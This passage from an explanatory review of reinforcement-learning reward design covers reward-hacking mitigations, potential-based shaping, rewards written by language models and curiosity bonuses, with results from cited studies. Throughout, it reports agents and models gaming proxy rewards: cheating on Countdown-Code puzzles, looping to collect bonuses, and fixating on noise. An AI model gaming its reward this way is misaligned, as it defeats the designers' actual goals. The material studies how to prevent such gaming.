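Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a puzzle, an honest attempt earns only 0.1 on average, less than a cheat. A penalty of this size therefore discourages cheating more on easy problems than on hard ones. The penalty also depends on detecting the cheat, which is simple in Countdown-Code because every cheat changes a part of the files that should stay the same. Few real tasks have such a clear sign of cheating.

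**Staying close to a reference policy.** The motorway agent did something that human drivers almost never do, which was to stop on a slip road and stay there. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy, since the proxy may no longer be reliable there. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

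where both improvements are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how far the agent's mix of states and actions has moved from that of the reference policy. It grows rapidly when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does. The closer r is to 1, the further the agent can safely go.

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares only the actions chosen in each state, so it can miss gradual changes. For example, an insulin agent that gives slightly too little at every dose always stays close to the reference policy in its actions, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true return when the penalty compares both states and actions. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

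| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, training on the proxy alone did far worse than not training at all. With the penalty, the traffic and insulin agents achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward. The COVID agent achieved only 11 per cent, so staying close to the reference policy can prevent harm but still give up most of the benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true return, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

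**Repairing the reward.** Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to it:

new reward = proxy + correction

The method first trains an agent on the proxy and then asks a judge to compare its attempts with those of a reference policy. In the corridor, the judge might see one robot looping beside the goal and another wandering about until it arrives, and would prefer the second. The reward could be made to match this preference by raising it for wandering or lowering it for looping. The method favours lowering the reward for the worse attempt, on the assumption that most flawed proxies reward bad behaviour too highly. Where the proxy already matches the judge's preferences, the method changes the reward as little as possible. It then retrains the agent on the new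 reward and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this method on traffic, COVID, insulin and a small gardening task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. The alternatives included learning a reward entirely from comparisons and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. The method usually needed fewer comparisons, and it still did well when the reference policy was random. In the insulin task, though, the agent got worse again if it trained on the repaired reward for long enough.

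The judge in these experiments was a program that consulted the true reward, with some random error. Real judges would find the work much harder. One attempt at the insulin task has 5,760 five-minute steps, so a doctor would have to compare two 20-day courses of treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the proof assumes error-free judgements and covers only those two policies, so it does not show that the repaired reward is unhackable in general.

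**Training for the worst plausible reward.** Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not try to find the true reward. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

maximise over policies [ minimum over plausible rewards of J(policy, reward) ]

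They show that this amounts to maximising the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, much as in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A lower r makes the agent more cautious. The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy return at r = 0.9 and more than three times its weight at r = 0.3.

The resulting agents were trained for the worst plausible reward and, as expected, did better under it than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Under the true reward they were competitive. Liu and colleagues also tried a version for designers who know which factors matter, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, but not how much each one matters. With this version, the designer can see which factor an agent is neglecting and correct the proxy. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a factor that the designer had left out.

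This method does not need the true return to choose r. Liu and colleagues picked the values of r that gave the best worst-case results, and these values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. The guarantee no longer applies if the real correlation is lower than the chosen r.

Both methods have trouble with situations that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation gives no information about the true reward there. A separate neural network has to detect when the agent is entering such a situation. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly kept agents out of unfamiliar situations more often, but required extra computation in every round of training. In the COVID and insulin tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar situations, and the researchers could not rule out that it had missed them.

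## When can extra rewards speed up learning without changing the goal?

The corridor robot looped beside the goal because each step towards it earned a bonus and each step away cost nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives every state a score, Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

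F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, whichever potentials the designer chooses. The choice does affect how fast the agent learns, and a poor one can make learning slower than it would be without shaping.

### Why the extra rewards cancel out

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

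[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the episode ends in a state with potential zero, or if it never ends, because γ^T then shrinks towards zero. The total extra reward therefore depends only on where the agent started, so it adds the same number to the return of every policy and can't change which policy is best. The terms cancel for every possible sequence of states, so the result also holds on average when outcomes are random.

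In the corridor, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, which is −10 in cell 0, −1 in cell 9 and 0 at the goal. The first step to the right then earns an extra reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. For every policy that starts in cell 0, the discounted extra rewards add up to exactly 10.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With +1 per step towards the goal | With potential-based shaping |
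|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.14 | 18.7 | 19.14 |
| Step right and left for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 10 |
| Push against the wall for ever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, the robot gains 10 without moving because each push against the wall earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. Repeated on every tick forever, that reward has a discounted value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on Ng and colleagues' paper, Klassen (2016) points out that shaping also leaves the differences in value between policies unchanged, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

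The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal set by the original reward. If the robot earns +10 for reaching cell 10 without its parcel, it still earns that reward after shaping. Potential-based shaping can't fix a flawed proxy, and by speeding up learning it could help the agent find the flaw sooner.

### Can other bonuses be safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of bonus for moving between states is safe in general. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this does not rule out every other bonus. The converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what else earns a reward. With that knowledge, a designer can sometimes use another kind of bonus safely.

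A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away is not potential-based when γ is 0.99, because it leaves out the discount. In the corridor, the robot still walks straight to the goal with this reward. But suppose the task were to wait in cell 0, for a reward of 0.001 per tick, and the far end were worth nothing. Waiting for ever would return 0.1, while walking to the far end would collect bonuses worth 9.56, so the robot would leave. Potential-based shaping would add 10 to the return from both waiting and walking, so waiting would still be better.

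Researchers have since found other safe forms under additional assumptions, including some for curiosity bonuses.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with a table of Q-values can get the same effect without any extra rewards. Suppose two robots have the same experiences. One starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with the potential of each cell in both of that cell's entries. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 changes their entries for "right in cell 0" as follows:

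- With shaping: 0 + 0.5 × (1.09 + 0.99 × 0 − 0) = 0.545
- With starting values: −10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.99 × (−9) + 10) = −9.455

Both entries rise by 0.545. Wiewiora proves by induction that every later update matches too, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a cell, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. Robots that choose by comparing values, including those that sometimes move at random, therefore behave identically. For such agents, Wiewiora advises filling the table with the potentials and leaving the reward unchanged.

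The result also explains why a penalty for every move can replace optimistic starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward has the same effect as a constant potential of c / (γ − 1). For a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is 100, which is like raising every starting Q-value by 100.

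However, the cancellation requires a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, and a constant penalty does not meet this condition. Suppose a pit replaces the wall beside cell 0, and the episode ends when the robot falls in. If the only reward is −1 per move, jumping into the pit gives a return of −1 and walking to the goal gives −9.56, so the best policy is to jump. This problem did not arise in the searches that Koenig and Simmons analysed because they could end only at the goal.

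Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold for every agent, and it fails if the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the size of the Q-values, not just the differences between them. Shaping is more useful for networks than for tables because shaping rewards arrive with every step, while a network's starting values can drift.

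### Why learning can still be slow

The ideal potential seems to be the best return available from each state. Every correct move would then earn a shaped reward of exactly zero and every mistake would earn less, so the agent could tell them apart immediately. But a designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues instead estimated them in a grid where a fifth of all moves went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8, since the agent would cover about 0.8 cells per move on average.

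Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent this ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When its Q-values started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and a starting value of 0.01 solved that problem. The agent needs many tries to lower values that start too high, as it does without shaping, and it repeats its early mistakes when they start too low.

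The corridor robot can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose all its Q-values start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and its first move is into the wall. The reward of 0.1 raises the value of "left" above that of "right", which is still 0, so the robot pushes against the wall again. After 12 pushes, the value of "left" is 1.14, more than the 1.09 that a first step to the right would earn. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the robot will find this out only through random moves.

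**Shifting the potential.** Adding 10 to every potential outside the goal removes this trap. The potential is then simply the number of the cell, and pushing against the wall in cell 0 earns nothing. The best policy does not change, because a constant added to every potential changes every return by the same amount. Müller and Kudenko worked out which constant to use. For a potential that runs from 0 to 1, they add b / (γ − 1), where

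b = (1 − γ) × starting Q-value − ordinary reward per step

This raises every reward by b, except on the last move of an episode. The aim is to make moves to a higher potential look better than untried actions, and all other moves look worse. In the grid experiments, only agents with the matching constant learned the task within 250,000 steps.

They also tested the shift on DQN. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, every step gives a reward of −1. A shift of b = 1, which cancels this penalty, gave the best results, and the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 per step, shaping helped when b was zero or negative. With a positive b, the agent hardly learned.

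The potential has to be zero at every ending, so the shift can't apply there. If the corridor's potential is the cell number, the last step earns −9 from shaping and +10 for the goal, a total of 1. With a goal reward of only 5, the total would be −4. Walking to the goal would still be the best policy, but the negative total would at first discourage the robot from returning there. A positive potential should therefore stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

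A negative potential has the opposite problem, because every ending earns a bonus. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, falling into the pit beside cell 0 earns 0 − (−10) = 10 at once, compared with 1.09 for a step to the right. Walking to the goal still returns more overall (19.14), but a robot that had never reached it could not have learned this. Giving the pit a nonzero potential would in effect change the reward for falling in, so it would not be a neutral fix.

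Time limits make it harder to add rewards without changing the goal. Müller and Kudenko treat running out of time as the end of an attempt and give it a potential of zero. In their grid with a reward of −1 per step, the matching constant made the potentials strongly negative, so running out of time earned a large bonus. Some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier attempt had timed out and never learned to reach the goal.

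A positive potential can also penalise slow progress. With γ = 0.99, a robot at a potential of 8 that moves forward by 0.05 of a cell earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 8.05 − 8 = −0.03. A negative potential can reward equally small steps backwards. In real-time control, a shorter tick means a smaller movement per step, so if the designer shortens the tick but leaves γ unchanged, a potential that used to reward progress may start to penalise it.

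### A test with lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured several of these effects in 160 training runs. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal in the opposite corner. In one task, LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. In the other, SimpleCrossing, a wall replaced the lava. The layout changed every episode. The agent learned with PPO, had no memory, and saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

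The researchers compared two negative potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other on the length of the shortest open path. Like the looping corridor robot, a third kind of agent received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance fell but no penalty when it rose. The table shows averages over ten runs on LavaCrossing. Where there are two figures, the first is for the larger view.

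| Extra reward | Average success rate during training | Final success rate | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 44% | 76% / 71% | 23% / 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% / 45% | 61% / 71% | 53% / 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% / 79% | 93% / 89% | 29% / 43% |
| Bonus that is not potential-based | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Only the shortest-path potential helped. Without shaping, most failed attempts late in training came from agents that never found the gap. The shortest-path potential guided agents through it, while the straight-line potential often pointed them at the lava. The evidence that the shortest-path potential was better than no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

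The bonus that was not potential-based prevented learning in all ten runs on LavaCrossing and all ten on SimpleCrossing. The agents moved in loops in almost every episode. This bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the failure came from the form of the reward, not the information in it.

Both potentials made early deaths more common, as expected from the rule for endings. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earned the same total shaping reward, and only reaching the goal earned any further reward, but an agent early in training had not yet learned this. In a simulator such deaths only waste time, but a real robot could be damaged.

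On SimpleCrossing, the agents learned well without shaping, and neither potential helped. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned. These three went in loops until time ran out, which earned them more total reward per attempt before discounting (about 2.6) than reaching the goal would have (about 2.1).

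The same can happen in the corridor. Without discounting, pushing against the wall for 205 ticks, or about ten seconds, earns more than walking to the goal. Discounting removes this advantage in theory, but PPO learns from rewards rescaled and summed over short stretches, so in practice discounting removes it only approximately.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding a constant to the potential so that standing still was penalized. Two of the ten agents still never learned, and on average the group learned more slowly than agents without shaping. The small reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation. The agent's value estimates also have to account for a potential that depends on the whole map, which the agent can't work out from its small view. This may be part of the problem, but the researchers did not test it.

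### Who supplies the potential?

The shortest-path potential came from a complete map, which the agent never saw. Some of the potential's advantage may therefore come from this extra information, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not measure how much. Many designers have no such map, and for a task such as opening a drawer it isn't obvious what distance to measure. Researchers have begun to ask AI models instead.

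Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It receives a one-line description of the goal and two images from the robot's attempts, and picks the image that is closer to the goal. A small network learns to give each image a score, r, that agrees with these choices:

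probability of preferring image 1 = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The method then maps the score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential, which keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. Every 4,000 steps, the vision-language model compares 20 more pairs of images, the network updates the potential, and the agent carries on training.

Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each. Agents using it learned faster than agents given only the sparse reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. On two simpler tasks, pressing a button and opening a window, every run came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. On the button task, the method also outperformed a dense reward written by people. Three tasks in a cluttered kitchen took longer, and their results were less consistent.

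The vision-language models chose correctly 48 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task, while always picking the same image would score about 50 per cent. One model picked the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, whatever the images showed. Gains were only slight on the two tasks where its accuracy was no better than chance. When the researchers replaced the model with artificial judges of known accuracy, learning clearly sped up once accuracy reached about 60 per cent.

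Errors did more damage when the agent received the network's score directly as a reward, in addition to the sparse one. The direct reward worked about as well as the potential on two of the five main tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. With potential-based shaping, wrong comparisons should slow training without changing the goal. In one test, agents still learned to open a door even when every comparison was wrong.

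The guarantee is incomplete because the potential changes during training. A 2012 extension of Ng and colleagues' theorem allows for this if each extra reward uses the old state's potential when the agent left it and the new state's potential when the agent arrived. Müller and Kudenko instead recalculate all stored rewards with the latest potential. Bahrpeyma explains that this gives the agent a series of problems, each with the same best policy as the original, but that no theorem covers how well the agent learns as one problem replaces another.

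The gains are also measured in environment steps, and the method needs extra computation to achieve them. A training run of a million steps needs about 5,000 comparisons. Müller and Kudenko limited the computation by choosing models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. The comparisons happen between stretches of training, so they don't delay the finished policy when it acts.

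### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward itself, as a short program. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The rewards it wrote were not potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to preserve the goal.

In one task, DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. PPO succeeded in 2.3 per cent of attempts with the sparse reward and in 58.3 per cent with rewards that Haiku wrote in one go. The 58.3 per cent is an average across rewards, some of which worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. On two other tasks, Haiku's rewards did worse than no shaping. In one of them, LavaGap, where the agent had to get past lava, they lowered the success rate from 64 to 38 per cent.

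Wang and colleagues found two common faults and a rarer one:

- **Too many small rewards.** One program paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect them. It solved the task only about 5 per cent of the time.
- **Misunderstanding the environment.** Some programs confused the numbers that stand for different actions, or used information that the environment did not provide.
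- **Rewards that were too weak.** Some bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

The researchers then had Haiku correct the rewards it had written. They trained an agent briefly on each one, measured the agent's success rate and total reward, and sent Haiku the results with a warning about any likely fault. After up to three corrections, the success rate on DoorKey rose to 97.6 per cent. On KeyCorridor, a harder task with a key and a door, it rose from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for a reward written by people.

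Better instructions at the start explain part of this improvement. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models a full description of the environment and a list of common faults before their first attempt. They also tried two larger models. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
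| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Corrections helped on average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after adjustment for the six comparisons. Haiku's first attempts were much better than before on both tasks. Generating several rewards, keeping the best and revising it without warnings worked about as well as the corrections.

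The warnings could also do harm. The automatic check flagged possible reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the check gave a warning every time, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of its rewards. On one of these tasks, Hopper, agents trained with the standard reward and no corrections scored 882, while agents trained on the corrected rewards for the same total number of episodes scored 525.

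Wang and colleagues recorded 466 calls to the language models, at an estimated total cost of $9.49. The extra training was a larger burden, because testing and correcting a reward could add 1,500 episodes to the usual 3,000. On DoorKey, training on the sparse reward for those extra episodes instead raised the success rate to only 4.7 per cent.

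## How do curiosity bonuses help, and when do they distract?

Potential-based shaping works well when somebody can say roughly which way the goal lies. A curiosity bonus, which the agent gives itself for meeting something new or surprising, needs no such knowledge. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the reward that such an agent trains on as

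total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The task reward is the reward the environment gives, such as the +10 at the end of the corridor. The designer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets how much the bonus counts. If β is too small, the agent explores little more than it would without a bonus, and if β is too large, the agent explores and neglects the task.

The bonus normally shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a state, so the agent should return to the task on its own. Most problems with curiosity bonuses arise when the bonus shrinks too slowly or not at all.

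### Four ways to reward novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use

bonus = 1 / √N(s′)

where N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state so far, including the latest. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Suppose the robot moves at random in the corridor with resets, where every move left sends it back to cell 0, and has not reached the goal after 1,024 moves. About half of those moves ended in cell 0, a quarter in cell 1, an eighth in cell 2, and so on.

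| Cell | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 512 | 128 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| Bonus | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The task reward has been zero on every move, but the bonus doubles every two cells to the right, so a robot that learns from it will head right. The bonus leads the robot towards the goal only because the goal is in the part of the corridor that the robot has seen least. If the goal were behind a door next to cell 0, the same bonus would lead the robot away from the goal.

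The robot still needs some random moves or optimistic starting values. The bonus shrinks but never becomes negative, so without them a first move into the wall can trap the robot there, as with the shaping reward earlier.

For camera images, which almost never repeat, a pseudo-count (a method from 2016) estimates how often the agent has seen something similar. A model gives each image a probability, ρ, and then a new probability, ρ′, after training on that image once more:

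pseudo-count ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

If the probability rises by a tenth, from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus is 0.32. If the probability doubles, the pseudo-count is 1 and the agent gets the full bonus of 1.

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which dates from 2017, rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder, φ, turns each observation into a short list of numbers, called features.
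2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after a move and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder trains to make this guess easier, so it learns to keep information about things that the agent's actions affect and has little reason to keep anything else.
3. A forward model predicts the next features, φ̂(s′), from the current features and the action.

The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

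bonus = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

A robot that has often moved right from cell 3 can predict the features of cell 4, so it earns almost no curiosity bonus for going there again.

Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, doesn't predict what happens next. It uses a neural network, f, whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output:

bonus = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

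The second network can match the random network's arbitrary output only for states similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new state.

These three bonuses fade over the whole of training. This can be a drawback if the agent has to cross familiar ground to reach unfamiliar ground, or if the layout changes in every episode. Never Give Up, a method from 2020, also rewards novelty within a single episode, using a memory that it clears when the episode ends. In the corridor, the simplest within-episode bonus would be

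bonus = 1 / √N_episode(s′)

where the count starts again from zero each time. Walking to the right would earn 1 for every new cell in the thousandth episode just as in the first, while stepping back and forth would earn less each time.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, test two more recent bonuses of this kind. NovelD combines the two time scales. Writing w for the RND error and α for a fixed weight, it pays

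bonus = max(w(s′) − α w(s), 0) on the first visit in an episode, and 0 afterwards

so the agent earns it for crossing from familiar into less familiar territory, once per episode. E3B pays

bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

where φ holds the features of the current observation and the matrix C sums up the features that the agent has already met in the episode, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. The bonus is large when the current features differ from all of these. If every cell of the corridor had a feature of its own, the formula would reduce to 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits in the episode.

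### What the bonuses achieved on Atari games

For years, researchers tested curiosity bonuses mainly on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must make a long series of correct moves through a temple full of traps before scoring any points. DQN scored almost no points, and agents with curiosity bonuses made the first real progress.

Ali Taïga and colleagues asked how much of this progress came from the bonuses. Earlier papers had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so the researchers tested every bonus with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, for 200 million frames of play. They compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, the common method of acting at random with a small probability.

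On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped. The ε-greedy agent did badly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The best score, about 5,000 points, came from pseudo-counts, the oldest of the bonuses.

The gains did not carry over to other games. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy exploration, and on one of those five, Gravitar, they did much worse. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one of the easier games, while ICM and RND only matched ε-greedy. Researchers had classed those six games as hard to explore because the original DQN failed at them, so later progress on them may have come from better learning algorithms.

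The comparison has two weaknesses. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus only on Montezuma's Revenge, which probably made the bonuses less suitable for other games. They also left out several techniques that RND's inventors had used with it and found critical to its performance.

In 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes how it used the Never Give Up bonus. Agent57 learned 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight β and discount factor, and a controller chose among them according to the scores they earned. It could therefore explore heavily in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in an easy game.

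But Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, which is about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second. Kapturowski and colleagues reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. They kept the 32 policies and mainly changed how the agent learned from its experience, for example by training each policy on all the records, not just the ones it had produced. Here too, much of the speedup came from the learning algorithm, not the bonus.

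Results also depend on what the agent observes. Kayal and colleagues compared several bonuses in small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. When the agent received a compact code for each nearby cell, it learned fastest with the count bonus in every task, and next fastest with ICM. When it received images of the same grids, the count bonus relied on a rough method of grouping similar images and did badly in most tasks. A bonus for choosing actions more randomly worked better with images because it doesn't depend on recognising states.

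### Which task rewards benefit from a bonus?

Malegaonkar and colleagues published a more controlled study in August 2026. They tested the two within-episode bonuses, NovelD and E3B, in three environments where the agent needs memory. They also varied the type of neural network, since some types store information over time better than others. Each result is the average of ten training runs.

In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and a step off the path sends it back to the start. The E3B bonus raised the success rate of two networks from about 17 per cent to 56 and 63 per cent. Two older types of network improved by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and a network without memory got worse. The bonus made all the agents try more cells, but this helped only those that could remember where they had stepped off the path.

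In a second environment, the agent has to look at an object near the start and remember it until it reaches a junction. Three networks never did better than chance without a bonus, but reached between 91 and 98 per cent with E3B. The agent had to remember only one thing, so nearly any memory was enough once it had learned to look. In a third environment, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and repeats them in reverse order. Neither bonus made a meaningful difference there, because the agent didn't need to explore to see the symbols.

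Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the task reward in MysteryPath and left everything else the same. The table gives the success rates of RetNet, one of the better networks.

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Goal, and a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Goal, and a reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
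| Goal, and a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 7% | 55% | 53% |

With a dense reward for progress along the path, the agent learned what it needed to remember, and it did better without E3B. E3B also lowered the success rate of three other networks under this reward. NovelD did less harm, probably because it gives a bonus only on first visits. The tiny reward for re-entering known cells came as often as the reward for progress but contained no useful information, and agents that received it still needed a curiosity bonus.

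The penalty had the most surprising effect. No network learned the task with it, even though it was only 1/128 per step and the best policy never incurs it. The agents stayed in cells they knew to be safe until time ran out. Koenig and Simmons had found that a penalty for every move makes search much faster, but in their problem standing still was penalized as much as searching, whereas in MysteryPath it carried no penalty. Either bonus restored learning, even though NovelD's bonus per step was only about a third the size of the penalty.

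These results come from small grids and a single on-policy algorithm, so they may not apply to robots or to bonuses that fade throughout training.

### When noise holds the agent's attention

Suppose a screen beside cell 0 of the corridor shows a new random pattern on every tick. A robot with a prediction-error bonus can learn to predict everything in the corridor except the next pattern. Once the rest of the corridor is predictable, only the screen still earns a bonus. If this comes to 0.1 per tick after multiplying by β, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, then pushing against the wall in front of the screen for ever returns

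0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

while walking to the goal returns 9.14. The best policy is to watch the screen.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) divides each observation into a predictable part and random noise. More experience reduces the error in the predictable part but not the error from the noise, and a bonus based on the total error doesn't separate the two. Count-based bonuses have the same weakness if the noise pattern is part of the state, because every pattern is new. The noise may already be present, like the screen in the corridor, or the agent may switch it on itself.

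*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with an RND bonus tend to seek out danger. Researchers have nicknamed this behavior "dancing with skulls".

This is reward hacking in the sense used earlier, with the total reward as the proxy. Switching from the walk to the screen raises the total return from 9.14 to 10 and lowers the task return from 9.14 to 0. The designer created this flaw by adding the bonus, and the task reward itself may be good.

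Hou and colleagues' remedy, learning progress monitoring (LPM), rewards the agent for improving its predictions. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation, and it retrains this model at regular intervals. The bonus compares the model's error before and after the latest retraining:

bonus = expected log error before − log error after

If the error in a new room falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = 0.69. The error in front of the screen stays at 0.4, so the bonus there is zero.

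A second network estimates the earlier error by learning what error to expect for each observation and action. The researchers prove that comparing two individual errors is not enough, because the result can be negative even when the model has learned something. With the expected error, the bonus is zero only when the model has learned nothing. The proof assumes normally distributed noise.

In one experiment on the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, Hou and colleagues gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents visited.

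| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error in learned features, as in ICM | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |

ICM's features should leave out anything the agent cannot influence, yet random numbers on the screen hurt ICM the most. This is probably because the agent's own actions triggered the numbers. They help the inverse model identify which action the agent has just taken, so the features retain them.

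LPM held up best under noise, but without noise several other methods explored more. In a three-room maze, LPM also covered the most ground when there was noise, and a within-episode method was narrowly ahead when there was none. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with LPM began to score well within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND. Designers who expect little randomness may gain nothing from LPM in some tasks, but it protects them if the environment turns out to be noisy.

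### Does a bonus pay for information or for variety?

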